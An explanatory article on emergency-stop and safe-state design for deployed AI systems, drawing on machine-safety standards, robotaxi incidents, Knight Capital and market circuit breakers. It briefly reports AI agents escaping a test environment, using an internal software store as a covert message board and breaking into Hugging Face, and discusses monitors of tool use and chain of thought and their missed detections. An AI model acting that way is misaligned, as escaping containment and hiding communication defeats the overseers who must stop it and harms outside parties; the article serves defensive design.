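# Safe-stop and emergency shutdown mechanisms for deployed AI systems

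## What is a safe stop, and how does it differ from switching a system off?

A safe-stop mechanism suspends an AI system that has begun to do unacceptable harm, and leaves the system and the people who depend on it in a safe condition. The idea is much older than AI. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and factory machines have a red button for the same purpose. In AI policy, the mechanism is usually called a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes this as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down whatever it believes is contributing to a harmful event. Despite the name, a working AI product rarely has a single switch with a single effect.

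Suppose 28 pupils in a chemistry lesson are each working with a chatbot tutor. One of them asks about a reaction, and the tutor starts to explain how to try it at home with two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. The teacher sees the screen and wants to stop it, which could be done at several levels. A filter could cut off the reply halfway. The teacher could close that pupil's session or turn the tutor off for the class. The company that sells the tutor could take it offline in every school. The developer of the underlying model could withdraw the model, which would also break every other product that runs on it.

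Each choice can go wrong. Removing only the reply lets the pupil ask again, and the same conversation may well lead to the same answer. Closing the session protects one pupil, but if the cause is an update the company installed that morning, the other 27 still have the same faulty tutor. Withdrawing the model would end the danger in this classroom but might also take away a hospital's working translation tool. None of these measures helps a pupil who has already read the recipe and needs to talk to an adult.

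### Models, systems and safe states

Part of the confusion comes from the word "AI", which covers several things a person might stop. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, separates the model from the system. A model is a computer program, often trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window or a content filter. A deployed AI system also includes the software, tools, accounts and people through which the model acts on real users or equipment. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as sending email or running code.

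Switching off a model may not stop the wider system from acting. If a company has set up its AI tutor to switch to a second model whenever the first one fails to respond, the pupil will see little change when the first is cut off. If an agent has already scheduled a batch of messages with a mail server, the messages will go out whether or not the model is running.

A safe stop brings a system to a safe state, even if that takes longer than cutting the power. In a safe state, the stopped system does no further harm, and its absence causes no avoidable harm. An emergency stop is the fastest available way to end a dangerous activity, whether a person or a monitoring system triggers it.

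Switching a system off achieves, at best, only the first half of a safe stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires designers of lifting machinery to ensure that a load cannot fall freely even if the power supply fails completely. It also allows certain circuits to stay live after a machine is isolated, for instance to hold parts in place. For AI, Song and colleagues give the example of driving, where a shutdown has to pass the task to another system that can reduce the risk. What counts as a safe state differs considerably between a car, a hospital ward and a classroom, but switching the system off is not enough to guarantee one in any of them.

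### From throttling to shutdown

Several actions fall between leaving a system alone and ending it. The table shows how they apply to the tutor and to an agent that sends email.

| Action | Chatbot tutor | Email agent | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Each reply waits for the teacher's approval | The agent can send 2 emails a minute, down from 20 | Everything, slowly |
| Remove a capability | The tutor loses open-ended chat and keeps its quizzes | The agent can write drafts but cannot send them | All the other functions |
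| Suspend a session | One pupil's conversation freezes | One run of the agent freezes | Every other session |
| Suspend the service | The tutor goes offline for a class, a school or all customers | Every run of the agent freezes | Stored work, ready to resume |
| Shut down | The company ends the programs and cancels their accounts and keys | The same | Nothing, until someone deploys the system afresh |

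Industrial robots that share a floor with workers already combine slowing down, the mildest response, with a full stop. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, describes a robot that slows down when its sensors first detect a person nearby and stops completely if the person comes closer.

Feldgoise and colleagues find the same range from narrow to broad measures in the layers beneath the product. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site. The organisation with technical control of a layer may not be the company that developed the AI. They advise looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. Blocking a malicious customer's access to a commercial model may be enough. An agent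 that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, with more organisations to coordinate.

The advice to take the narrowest measure is sound when somebody knows where the fault lies. In the first minutes often nobody does, so choosing the narrowest measure means guessing. A teacher who has seen one dangerous answer from an AI tutor cannot tell whether it was a one-off or the result of a bad update. There is therefore a case for suspending the tutor for the whole class, at the loss of part of a lesson, and restoring it pupil by pupil once the company has found the cause.

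### What machine safety had already settled

Engineers debated most of these questions long before chatbots existed, and two international standards contain much of what they agreed on. One is IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines. EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian edition of the current European text, has separate clauses for "emergency stop" and "emergency switching off", so machine builders already distinguish stopping a machine from switching it off.

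The standard sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power that drives the machine's moving parts:

- **Category 0:** the power goes at once. Schneider Electric, which makes such equipment, describes this as an uncontrolled stop, because whatever is moving coasts or drops as physics dictates.
- **Category 1:** the power stays on while the machine brakes, and goes once it has come to rest.
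- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

An emergency stop may be category 0 or category 1, but never category 2. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, which uses the identical categories in the American electrical standard NFPA 79, gives a fire as an example that calls for category 0 and a cold mill as one that calls for category 1. A cold mill holds sheet metal on a roll under high tension, and a sudden loss of power would leave the tension in the sheet, which might break. One machine can have both an emergency stop and a milder one. The red button on Universal Robots' robots triggers a category 1 stop, after which the drives lose power. When a light curtain or scanner detects someone, the robot makes a category 2 stop, in which the drives stay powered and the robot can resume without anyone resetting it.

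These categories apply loosely to software. Ending an agent's programs and cancelling its passwords at the same instant resembles category 0, and risks leaving a bank transfer half-finished or a file corrupted. Letting the agent finish or undo its current step before cancelling its access resembles category 1. Pausing it with its memory and passwords intact resembles category 2, which makes work easy to resume but would not qualify as an emergency stop under the machine builders' rule. The category 1 approach relies on the agent that has just misbehaved to finish or undo its step, much as a braking machine relies on its own drives to slow down. A sensible version therefore sets a deadline, after which separate software cancels the agent's access whether or not the agent has finished.

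The other standard, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the emergency stop itself. Its definition is narrower than the one above because a single human action has to start the function; automatic stops come under other headings. The standard requires the function to work at all times and to override every other function of the machine, without interfering with other protection such as fire suppression or the release of someone who is trapped, and without creating new hazards. The designer must also fix in advance each button's "span of control", the section of machinery it stops, which the teacher in the chemistry lesson did not have.

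Two of ISO's rules for emergency stops matter especially for AI. First, an emergency stop supplements other protection and may not replace it, so a press with a stop button still needs a guard, and an AI tutor with one still needs a content filter. Second, resetting the stop must not start the machine. A person has to release the button deliberately and then restart the machine in a separate step.

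In Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety*, control-system programmer Jeremy Pollard describes an accident caused by a machine restarting by itself after an emergency stop. A contractor had programmed an underground drilling machine so that the output driving its large hydraulic motor stayed latched through the stop. When the crew recovered from a stop, the motor restarted, and a hydraulic hose flexed and hit the operator, who was standing in an area that should be clear while the pump is running. An agent with a saved task list can fail in the same way. If it was stopped because it was sending wrong emails, it can resume sending them once someone clears the fault and restores the service.

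ISO also requires the designer to ensure that whoever presses the button need not first think through the consequences. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to find the least disruptive measure, which takes thought and information. The two are compatible only if people do that thinking beforehand. A teacher can have one control whose effect the school has already judged acceptable at any moment of any lesson, while staff at the company, who have more information and somewhat more time, choose among the wider measures.

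### The chain of a stop, and what delay costs

Every stop, whether it freezes a chat or powers down a data centre, goes through the same six steps. For example, an agent that a school office uses to write to parents might begin demanding fees they do not owe.

1. **Detect.** Somebody, or some monitor, notices. The clock has been running since the first wrong email, which may be well before the first complaint.
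2. **Decide.** A person judges that this warrants a stop and picks the action. If that person lacks stop authority, meaning the right to order a stop without first asking anyone else, the time spent finding a superior belongs here too.
3. **Command.** Someone gives the order. This takes seconds if the control is at hand and much longer if nobody can find the password.
4. **Propagate.** The order reaches every server, program and account through which the agent acts.
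5. **Confirm.** Someone checks that the emails have ceased, preferably in the mail server's records, since the agent's own status page may be wrong.
6. **Settle.** In-flight actions, those already sent to another system when the order came, run their course or someone cancels them.

Stop latency is the time from the start of the dangerous behaviour to the moment its effects end, and it is the sum of these delays:

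stop latency = detect + decide + command + propagate + confirm + settle

harm ≈ rate of harm × stop latency

Confirming that the system has stopped adds no time if the first order worked, because the check can run while the system settles into a safe state. If the order failed, this step lasts until somebody finds out and tries something else.

Suppose the agent sends 20 wrong emails a minute. The office takes 10 minutes to notice and 5 to decide, the order takes 1 minute to propagate, and the other links take negligible time. The agent sends 320 wrong emails in those 16 minutes: 200 before anyone notices, 100 while people decide, and 20 while the order propagates.

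Saving a minute at any stage prevents 20 emails, so the most useful changes are to the stages where the most time can be saved. Making propagation instantaneous would spare 20 parents an email, while halving the detection time would spare 100. Letting the office clerk stop the agent without ringing the head teacher would cut the time for deciding from 5 minutes to 1, sparing 80 parents with almost no effort. Much of the deciding can also happen in advance. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the person ordering a stop has to find out: where the incident comes from, which effective measure is the least disruptive, who controls it and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Of these, only the origin of the incident is wholly unknown beforehand.

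Throttling reduces the other factor in the product, the rate. If the monitor that raises the alarm at minute 10 also cuts the agent to 2 emails a minute while people deliberate, the remaining 6 minutes add 12 emails instead of 120, and the total falls to 212. A permanent limit of 5 a minute would bring the total down to 80 without anyone reacting faster, but a legitimate mailing to 600 parents would then take two hours instead of thirty minutes.

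The arithmetic assumes a steady rate. In-flight actions change the result slightly. If 40 emails are waiting in the mail server's queue when the agent stops, the total is 360 unless someone empties the queue, and parents who have already paid will need refunds. Growth has a much larger effect. If parents' replies set off further wrong emails, so that the rate starts at 20 a minute and doubles every five minutes, the same 16 minutes produce about 1,180 emails, some 170 of them in the last minute, so even a small reduction in propagation time becomes worthwhile.

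At the other extreme, a single act can cause nearly all the harm. If the agent attaches every pupil's medical record to its first email, stopping it in sixteen seconds rather than sixteen minutes makes little difference. Only a limit on which files the agent can open would have helped, and ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for that kind of protection.

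## What state should a stopped system be left in?

A factory press stopped with its power off is usually safe to be near, but a car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road is not, and a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. For systems like the car and the robot, the designer has to choose an end state and provide a way to reach it that still works when other parts have failed. Driverless taxi companies have had to make that choice on public roads, and several of their stops have gone badly.

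### Driverless cars and the minimal risk condition

The car industry calls its safe state the "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE's vocabulary for automated driving, and means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk need not be objectively minimal, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope. Both a car parked at the kerb and one stopped in a traffic lane fit the definition.

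On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over to the side of the road to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise's remote staff had a video link within five seconds of the collision, but the car was already pulling over by then. The car stopped only because her body held it back and made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, by Koopman's reading of the investigation, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

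Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the American road safety regulator, explains that the software could respond to a collision by pulling over or staying put. It classed this one as a side impact and pulled over when it should have stayed, and Cruise recalled 950 units of the driving system. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent, an engineering consultancy that took part in the investigation Cruise commissioned, found that the software made this decision because it had misidentified the woman's location, the point of impact on the car and the car's own position. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the manoeuvre that injured her was a safety feature operating as designed on false information.

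Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving. He suggests that Cruise may have designed it to move because the company had faced intense criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. Moving out of the way is sensible after a breakdown, when nobody is near the wheels. After a collision, the software may not have located everyone nearby, and finding them matters more than keeping the lane clear.

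Waiting for a person can fail when too many systems ask for help at once, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation and wait at the junction for the answer. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to a company statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But from about 5 pm, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

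Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, about 60, people had to retrieve the car by hand. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion, unrelated to traffic lights. A public hearing notice from the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives the number of stalled robotaxis as over 1,500, which appears to be the number of stops rather than cars.

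*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, in 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The agency found 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It says its records undercount the incidents and that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, which ended new trips but did not clear the cars already standing in the road.

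For a single car, waiting at a dark junction is cautious and usually brief. When hundreds of cars wait at once, they compete for the same remote staff, and each one blocks the road for longer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer requests to remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argues in the Cyprus Mail article that the government should also make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Such a backup would help in emergencies that nobody had anticipated, provided it did not depend on the same network or building as the main operation.

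Another mass stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 taxis run by Baidu halted across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger got out without help. China then stopped issuing permits for new driverless vehicles, as Alvarez reports in *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (2026).

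The state a car is left in also has to last until help arrives. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads after a fireworks display in San Francisco trapped about a dozen Waymos for so long that some ran out of battery. People at the scene also need a way to move a stopped car without its owner's help. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through a speaker on the car. If remote staff cannot move the car, they may release the controls to the firefighters. These steps take too long when a fire is burning and the firefighters are on hold with the company's hotline.

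### Robots that fall when the power goes

Two-legged robots cannot even stand still without power. A humanoid carries its weight high above small feet, so its motors must make constant corrections to keep it upright. If it loses power, the corrections stop and the robot can fall onto anyone nearby.

A humanoid robot can fall over even with its joints locked. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, notes in a study of future standards for humanoids that a robot arm bolted to the floor is conventionally considered safe with its brakes on and its power off. A humanoid braked in the same way may freeze mid-step in a pose where it cannot stay upright. The specialised safety standards for robots assume a base that is fixed or stable at rest, so their usual safe state does not carry over to humanoids.

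The alternative, which machine builders call a category 1 stop, is to keep the motors powered until the robot has settled. Agility Robotics chose this for its humanoid, Digit. Keeping the motors powered after someone presses the emergency stop lets Digit halt gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A powered stop depends on the balancing software, which may be the part that has failed. It may also require the robot to take another step or swing an arm, and either movement could hit someone. Most safety standards prohibit stops that introduce new hazards, but IEEE doubts that designers can always comply for a moving humanoid. There is also no agreed way to test how well the robot stops. Engineers normally rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, but a robot's chance of regaining its balance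 depends on what it was doing and on the floor. IEEE concludes that designers can reduce the hazard of falling but cannot eliminate it.

ISO's committee draft 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It proposes safety requirements for all their significant hazards, but only in workplaces closed to the public. A second part will cover installation. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports that the American delegation's leaders include engineers from Agility and Boston Dynamics, which make such robots. In the same article, Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer, says that humanoids cannot yet share space safely with people. Until they can, an empty area around the robot, wider than the robot is tall, protects people better than a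 stop button.

### When the safety check itself fails

Many systems run under a safety check, such as a content filter or a human reviewer, and the check can break while the system still works. A fail-closed system then stops, and a fail-open system carries on. The choice comes down to a comparison:

fail closed if (harm of continuing unchecked) > (harm of the service being absent)

Both sides of the comparison are expected harms over the time the check is likely to be unavailable, so a rare but severe harm can outweigh a frequent minor one.

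Suppose a content generator, such as the chatbot tutor in the chemistry lesson, gives one dangerous answer in every 10,000 replies without its filter. If each of 28 pupils receives ten replies per lesson, the class receives 280, so a dangerous answer appears about once every 36 lessons. Failing closed therefore disrupts about 36 lessons for each dangerous answer it prevents. The tutor should still fail closed if that answer might be a recipe for toxic gas and the teacher can use a textbook instead. Ending the chat while a pupil is in distress would add to the harm of failing closed.

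For a patient alarm, stopping is usually more dangerous than continuing. A hospital might use an AI system to screen the alarms from bedside monitors and hold back the false ones. If the program checking the AI's accuracy crashed and the whole alarm shut down, a patient could stop breathing without anyone knowing. The alarm should instead fail open and clearly warn staff that the check is gone. Better still, it could bypass the AI and pass on every alarm. Nurses would then face many false alarms, which may slow their response to real ones, so the bypass is tolerable for an hour but becomes risky if it lasts a week.

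A door lock shows why the comparison should cover each function separately. If a face-recognition lock on a medicine store loses its connection, people inside must still be able to leave in a fire, but strangers must not be able to get in. A mechanical handle on the inside lets the door fail open for people leaving and closed for people entering.

Waymo's cars failed closed when confirmation did not arrive, which was right for a single car but harmful when hundreds did it at once. The harm from losing a service can grow faster than the number of systems that stop, so a designer who compares the harms of stopping and continuing for only one unit will miss this effect. The same problem arises when many businesses depend on one AI model.

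### Actions already on their way

Stopping a software agent can leave its actions in progress. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending, has completed or can still be stopped. Connected services can continue processing earlier instructions while the agent's own dashboard shows no activity.

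Engineers have three common ways to limit the damage, and each deals with a different problem:

- **Idempotent requests** have the same effect whether they arrive once or several times. The sender attaches a unique key, and the receiving system ignores any repeat of a key it has already processed.
- **Holding periods** delay an action for a fixed time, during which someone can cancel it.
- **Compensating actions** counteract something that has already happened. A refund is the usual example.

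A holding period works only if it is longer than people take to react. The school office in the earlier example took 16 minutes to stop an agent that was sending 20 wrong emails a minute. If the mail server had held every message for 20 minutes, all 320 would still have been in its queue and the office could have deleted them. A ten-minute hold would have released the first 120. However, a hold also delays every legitimate email, including one telling parents that the school is closing early.

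To see how the three relate, suppose the school's agent has to pay a coach company £180 but enters £1,800 by mistake.

1. At 10:00 the agent writes the amount and a unique key, "invoice-417", to a log, then sends both to the payment service.
2. The service stores the key and holds the payment as pending until 10:30.
3. At 10:02 a monitor flags the amount, and the office clerk stops the agent. The connection has dropped in the meantime, so the log shows an instruction going out and no reply. The clerk cannot tell from the log whether the service received it.
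4. The clerk asks the payment service directly for the status of "invoice-417".
5. If the payment is pending, the clerk cancels it. If the service has no record of it, the clerk has the service block the key, because the instruction may still arrive. If the payment has gone through, the clerk asks the coach company to return £1,620, the amount overpaid.
6. The clerk enters the outcome in the log before anyone restarts the agent. Where no money has left the account, the clerk then pays the correct £180 under a new key.

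Without the idempotency key, a restarted agent might find a payment request with no reply, assume that it had failed and send it again, and the coach company would receive £3,600. The key prevents the duplicate but doesn't correct the amount, so the company would still receive the incorrect £1,800.

The refund is the weakest of these protections because it depends on the coach company's cooperation and may take days. Some actions cannot be compensated for. An apology, for example, does not make a leaked medical record private again. Such actions need a holding period or a person's approval before they happen.

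### Restarting

People reach into a stopped machine to clear a jam or crawl under it to free someone, and it can injure them if it starts again. In the accident Control Design describes, a hydraulic hose hit the operator of a drilling machine because the motor restarted by itself after an emergency stop. A machine that loses power also stays wherever it was in its cycle, possibly halfway through a movement, so continuing from that point is seldom safe. Jeremy Pollard, who investigated the accident, concludes that a machine should restart in a recovery mode that does nothing unexpected and lets the operator decide what happens next.

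The Cruise car made the same kind of automatic restart. It was stationary for a twentieth of a second, too short a time for anyone to look underneath. Koopman says a car should move again after a collision only if the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous. Emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

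A restart therefore needs two confirmations, often from different people. Someone at the scene must confirm that it is clear, and someone who understands the system must show that the cause is gone. Gulf News advises businesses to decide before any incident who can approve a restart, since technical staff may know how to disconnect a system while business and risk staff know what an interruption would affect. Approval by the person who loses the most money from the interruption would be a poor safeguard.

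Gathering good evidence that the cause is gone takes time. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. It then produced an update that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October, and installed it first on test cars with human supervisors. In Wuhan, Baidu's cars were back in normal operation by the next morning while the cause was still under investigation, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026). By the end of April, Alvarez reports, Baidu's service in the city had been suspended and the cause was still unconfirmed. A system can restart sooner when the cause is external and easy to see. Waymo resumed service the day after the San Francisco power cut began, except in areas that still had no electricity.

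Operators should restore a system's safeguards before letting it act again. For the school's email agent, the office would first restore the monitor and the stop control and check that both work. It would then delete the old task list, deal with any messages still in the queue and let the agent write drafts without sending them. If the drafts are sound, the agent can start sending at 2 emails a minute, which limits the damage if the fault is still there, and later return to its usual 20.

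## When should a stop be triggered, and who decides?

Whoever orders a stop usually has to do it before knowing whether the danger is real. A teacher who glimpses an alarming answer on a pupil's screen may have misread it, and a payment that looks wrong to a monitor may be correct. Waiting for certainty lets harm build up, but stopping at every suspicion would make the system useless. How much suspicion justifies a stop depends on how much harm would come from missing a real danger and from stopping unnecessarily.

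### A threshold for stopping

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss from carrying on if it is, and C the cost of a needless stop. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since the stop is needless only if there was no danger. Stopping is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which works out as:

stop if p > C / (C + L)

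Suppose the school office suspects that its email agent is demanding fees parents do not owe. Pausing the agent for ten minutes while a clerk checks would cost £20 in staff time. If the emails are wrong, refunds and apologies will cost £1,980. The office should therefore pause the agent if the probability that the emails are wrong is above 20 / (20 + 1,980), or 1%. Shutting the agent down for the week and writing to parents by hand would cost £660, which raises the threshold to 25%. A clerk who thinks there is a 10% chance that the emails are wrong should pause the agent but not shut it down.

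L includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it is small once an agent has leaked the records. C includes any harm the stop itself causes, such as the delay to an ambulance when a Waymo stalled in San Francisco.

The formula also treats the choice as final, but people can often wait for better evidence. A pause gives the clerk time to look for that evidence without letting more wrong emails go out.

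Nobody will know p or L exactly, but a rough estimate is enough to tell a 1% threshold from a 50% one. Someone who waits until the danger seems more likely than not is using a 50% threshold, which is right only if a needless stop would be as bad as the danger.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can raise an alarm that is probably false, because dangerous sessions are so rare. Suppose a monitor watches a chatbot tutor used in many schools. It catches 95% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million sessions, the results would be:

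| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, but an alarm still raises the probability of danger from 0.01% to 0.94%. Catching every dangerous session would barely improve the 0.94% figure, while cutting false alarms from 1% of safe sessions to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%.

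A detection rate of 95% is also optimistic. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the AI company Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in every trial. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence of safety, and people need a way to stop a system without waiting for one.

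Under the threshold rule, a 0.94% chance of danger justifies a stop only if the danger is more than about 105 times as harmful as a needless stop. Freezing one pupil's chat for two minutes easily passes that test when the danger is a recipe for toxic gas, so the monitor can do it automatically. The same reasoning doesn't extend to taking the tutor offline in every school, because if each alarm did that, about one session in a hundred would shut down the whole service.

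A full shutdown needs confirmation first. If a second check is as accurate as the monitor and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it will confirm about 90 of the real dangers and 100 of the false alarms. A confirmed alarm then has a 47% probability of being real, so a stop is worthwhile even if the danger would do only slightly more harm than the interruption. However, requiring confirmation means that five additional dangerous sessions are missed.

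A second check adds much less if it shares the monitor's weaknesses. Two filters that flag any mention of bleach will both wrongly flag every chemistry lesson about it. A teacher who knows what the class is studying is a better second check than another copy of the filter.

A sudden change in the number of alarms is also informative. If an AI tutor normally triggers ten alarms an hour and triggers 200 an hour after an update, something has probably changed, even if nobody has confirmed any of them.

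### Automatic stops, human stops and pausing by default

An automatic stop acts in seconds and works at night, but it also acts on false alarms. A person can weigh the circumstances, at the cost of delay, and may be asleep or in a meeting. A default to pause combines the two. The alarm starts a clock, and the activity pauses unless someone clears the alarm in time. The three differ most when nobody answers or the people who answer are unsure:

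| Trigger | Responders judge the alarm false | Nobody answers | Responders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | They restart the system | It stays stopped | It stays stopped |
| Human decision | The system carries on | It carries on | It usually carries on |
| Default to pause | The system carries on | It pauses when time runs out | It pauses when time runs out |

OpenAI made pausing the default in August 2026, a month after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes monitors that examine its models' tool use and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

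The rule has two separate 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts also page staff, day or night. If the safety, security and research teams are paged and "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Each press account gives part of the rule. Axios describes the 30 minutes as the time staff have to identify a false alarm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article says staff will hear of a problem within 30 minutes and that unresolved issues will pause the work automatically. OpenAI's own wording leaves the pause to its staff. The company was still building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page, so the published rule dealt better with cases where staff were unsure about an alert than with cases where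 nobody responded.

The August rule also makes responders establish whether an alert is a false positive. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents using an internal software store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the August rule, the same findings should lead to a pause, because the alert was not a false positive.

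OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own retrospective estimate, and an earlier alert helps only if the people who receive it act on it.

Thirty minutes may be too long for a fast-moving agent, and if notification also takes its full 30 minutes, the activity can run for an hour. Pausing by default also becomes unworkable when alarms are common. At 10,000 alarms per million sessions, reviewers would either clear alarms without reading them or let the service pause constantly. An attacker could also cause a pause by setting off more alarms than the staff can review. Reserving the rule for the most severe alerts, as OpenAI does, reduces both problems but makes it critical to rank alerts correctly.

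### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. When its software failed on 1 August 2012, it had neither an automatic stop that covered the fault nor a procedure for its staff to follow. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American markets regulator, traces the failure to an update of the program that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order activated it. The old code could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading.

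- **8:01 am:** An internal system began sending emails that named the error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 am:** The market opened and the faulty server began trading. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account.
- **The next 45 minutes:** Technology staff looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run the old code too.

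By the time the orders stopped, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

The account where the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. The firm's main risk screen raised no alarm and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Knight already had an automatic shutdown elsewhere, for some of one trading group's strategies.

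Suppose that disconnecting the program for the morning would have cost Knight $10 million in lost business. Against a possible loss of $460 million, disconnecting was worthwhile if the chance of that loss was more than about 2%. Nobody knew at 9:31 how large the loss would be, but a position growing by millions of dollars a second was enough reason to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. Disconnecting would also have made the attempted repair harmless. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

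### Circuit breakers in the stock market

Stock exchanges settle the question in advance. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a fixed amount. In the United States, the trigger is the fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading halts for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13% | The same |
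| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, recounts the decades it took to choose those numbers. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987, the exchanges introduced halts at falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but that October a fall of only 4.54% halted the market. The index had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, the index fell further, and a second halt closed the market for the day.

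The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10%. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in minutes without reaching it, and the exchanges later adopted today's levels. If an AI company sets a trigger at 1,000 flagged sessions a day, that number will likewise become outdated as the company gains customers. A trigger based on the proportion of flagged sessions would last longer, but it would also need regular review.

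A much smaller automatic stop did operate during the Flash Crash. At about 2:45 pm, software at the futures exchange CME paused trading in one important contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. Share prices began to recover at about the same time. The timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, but a false alarm would have interrupted trading in that contract for only five seconds.

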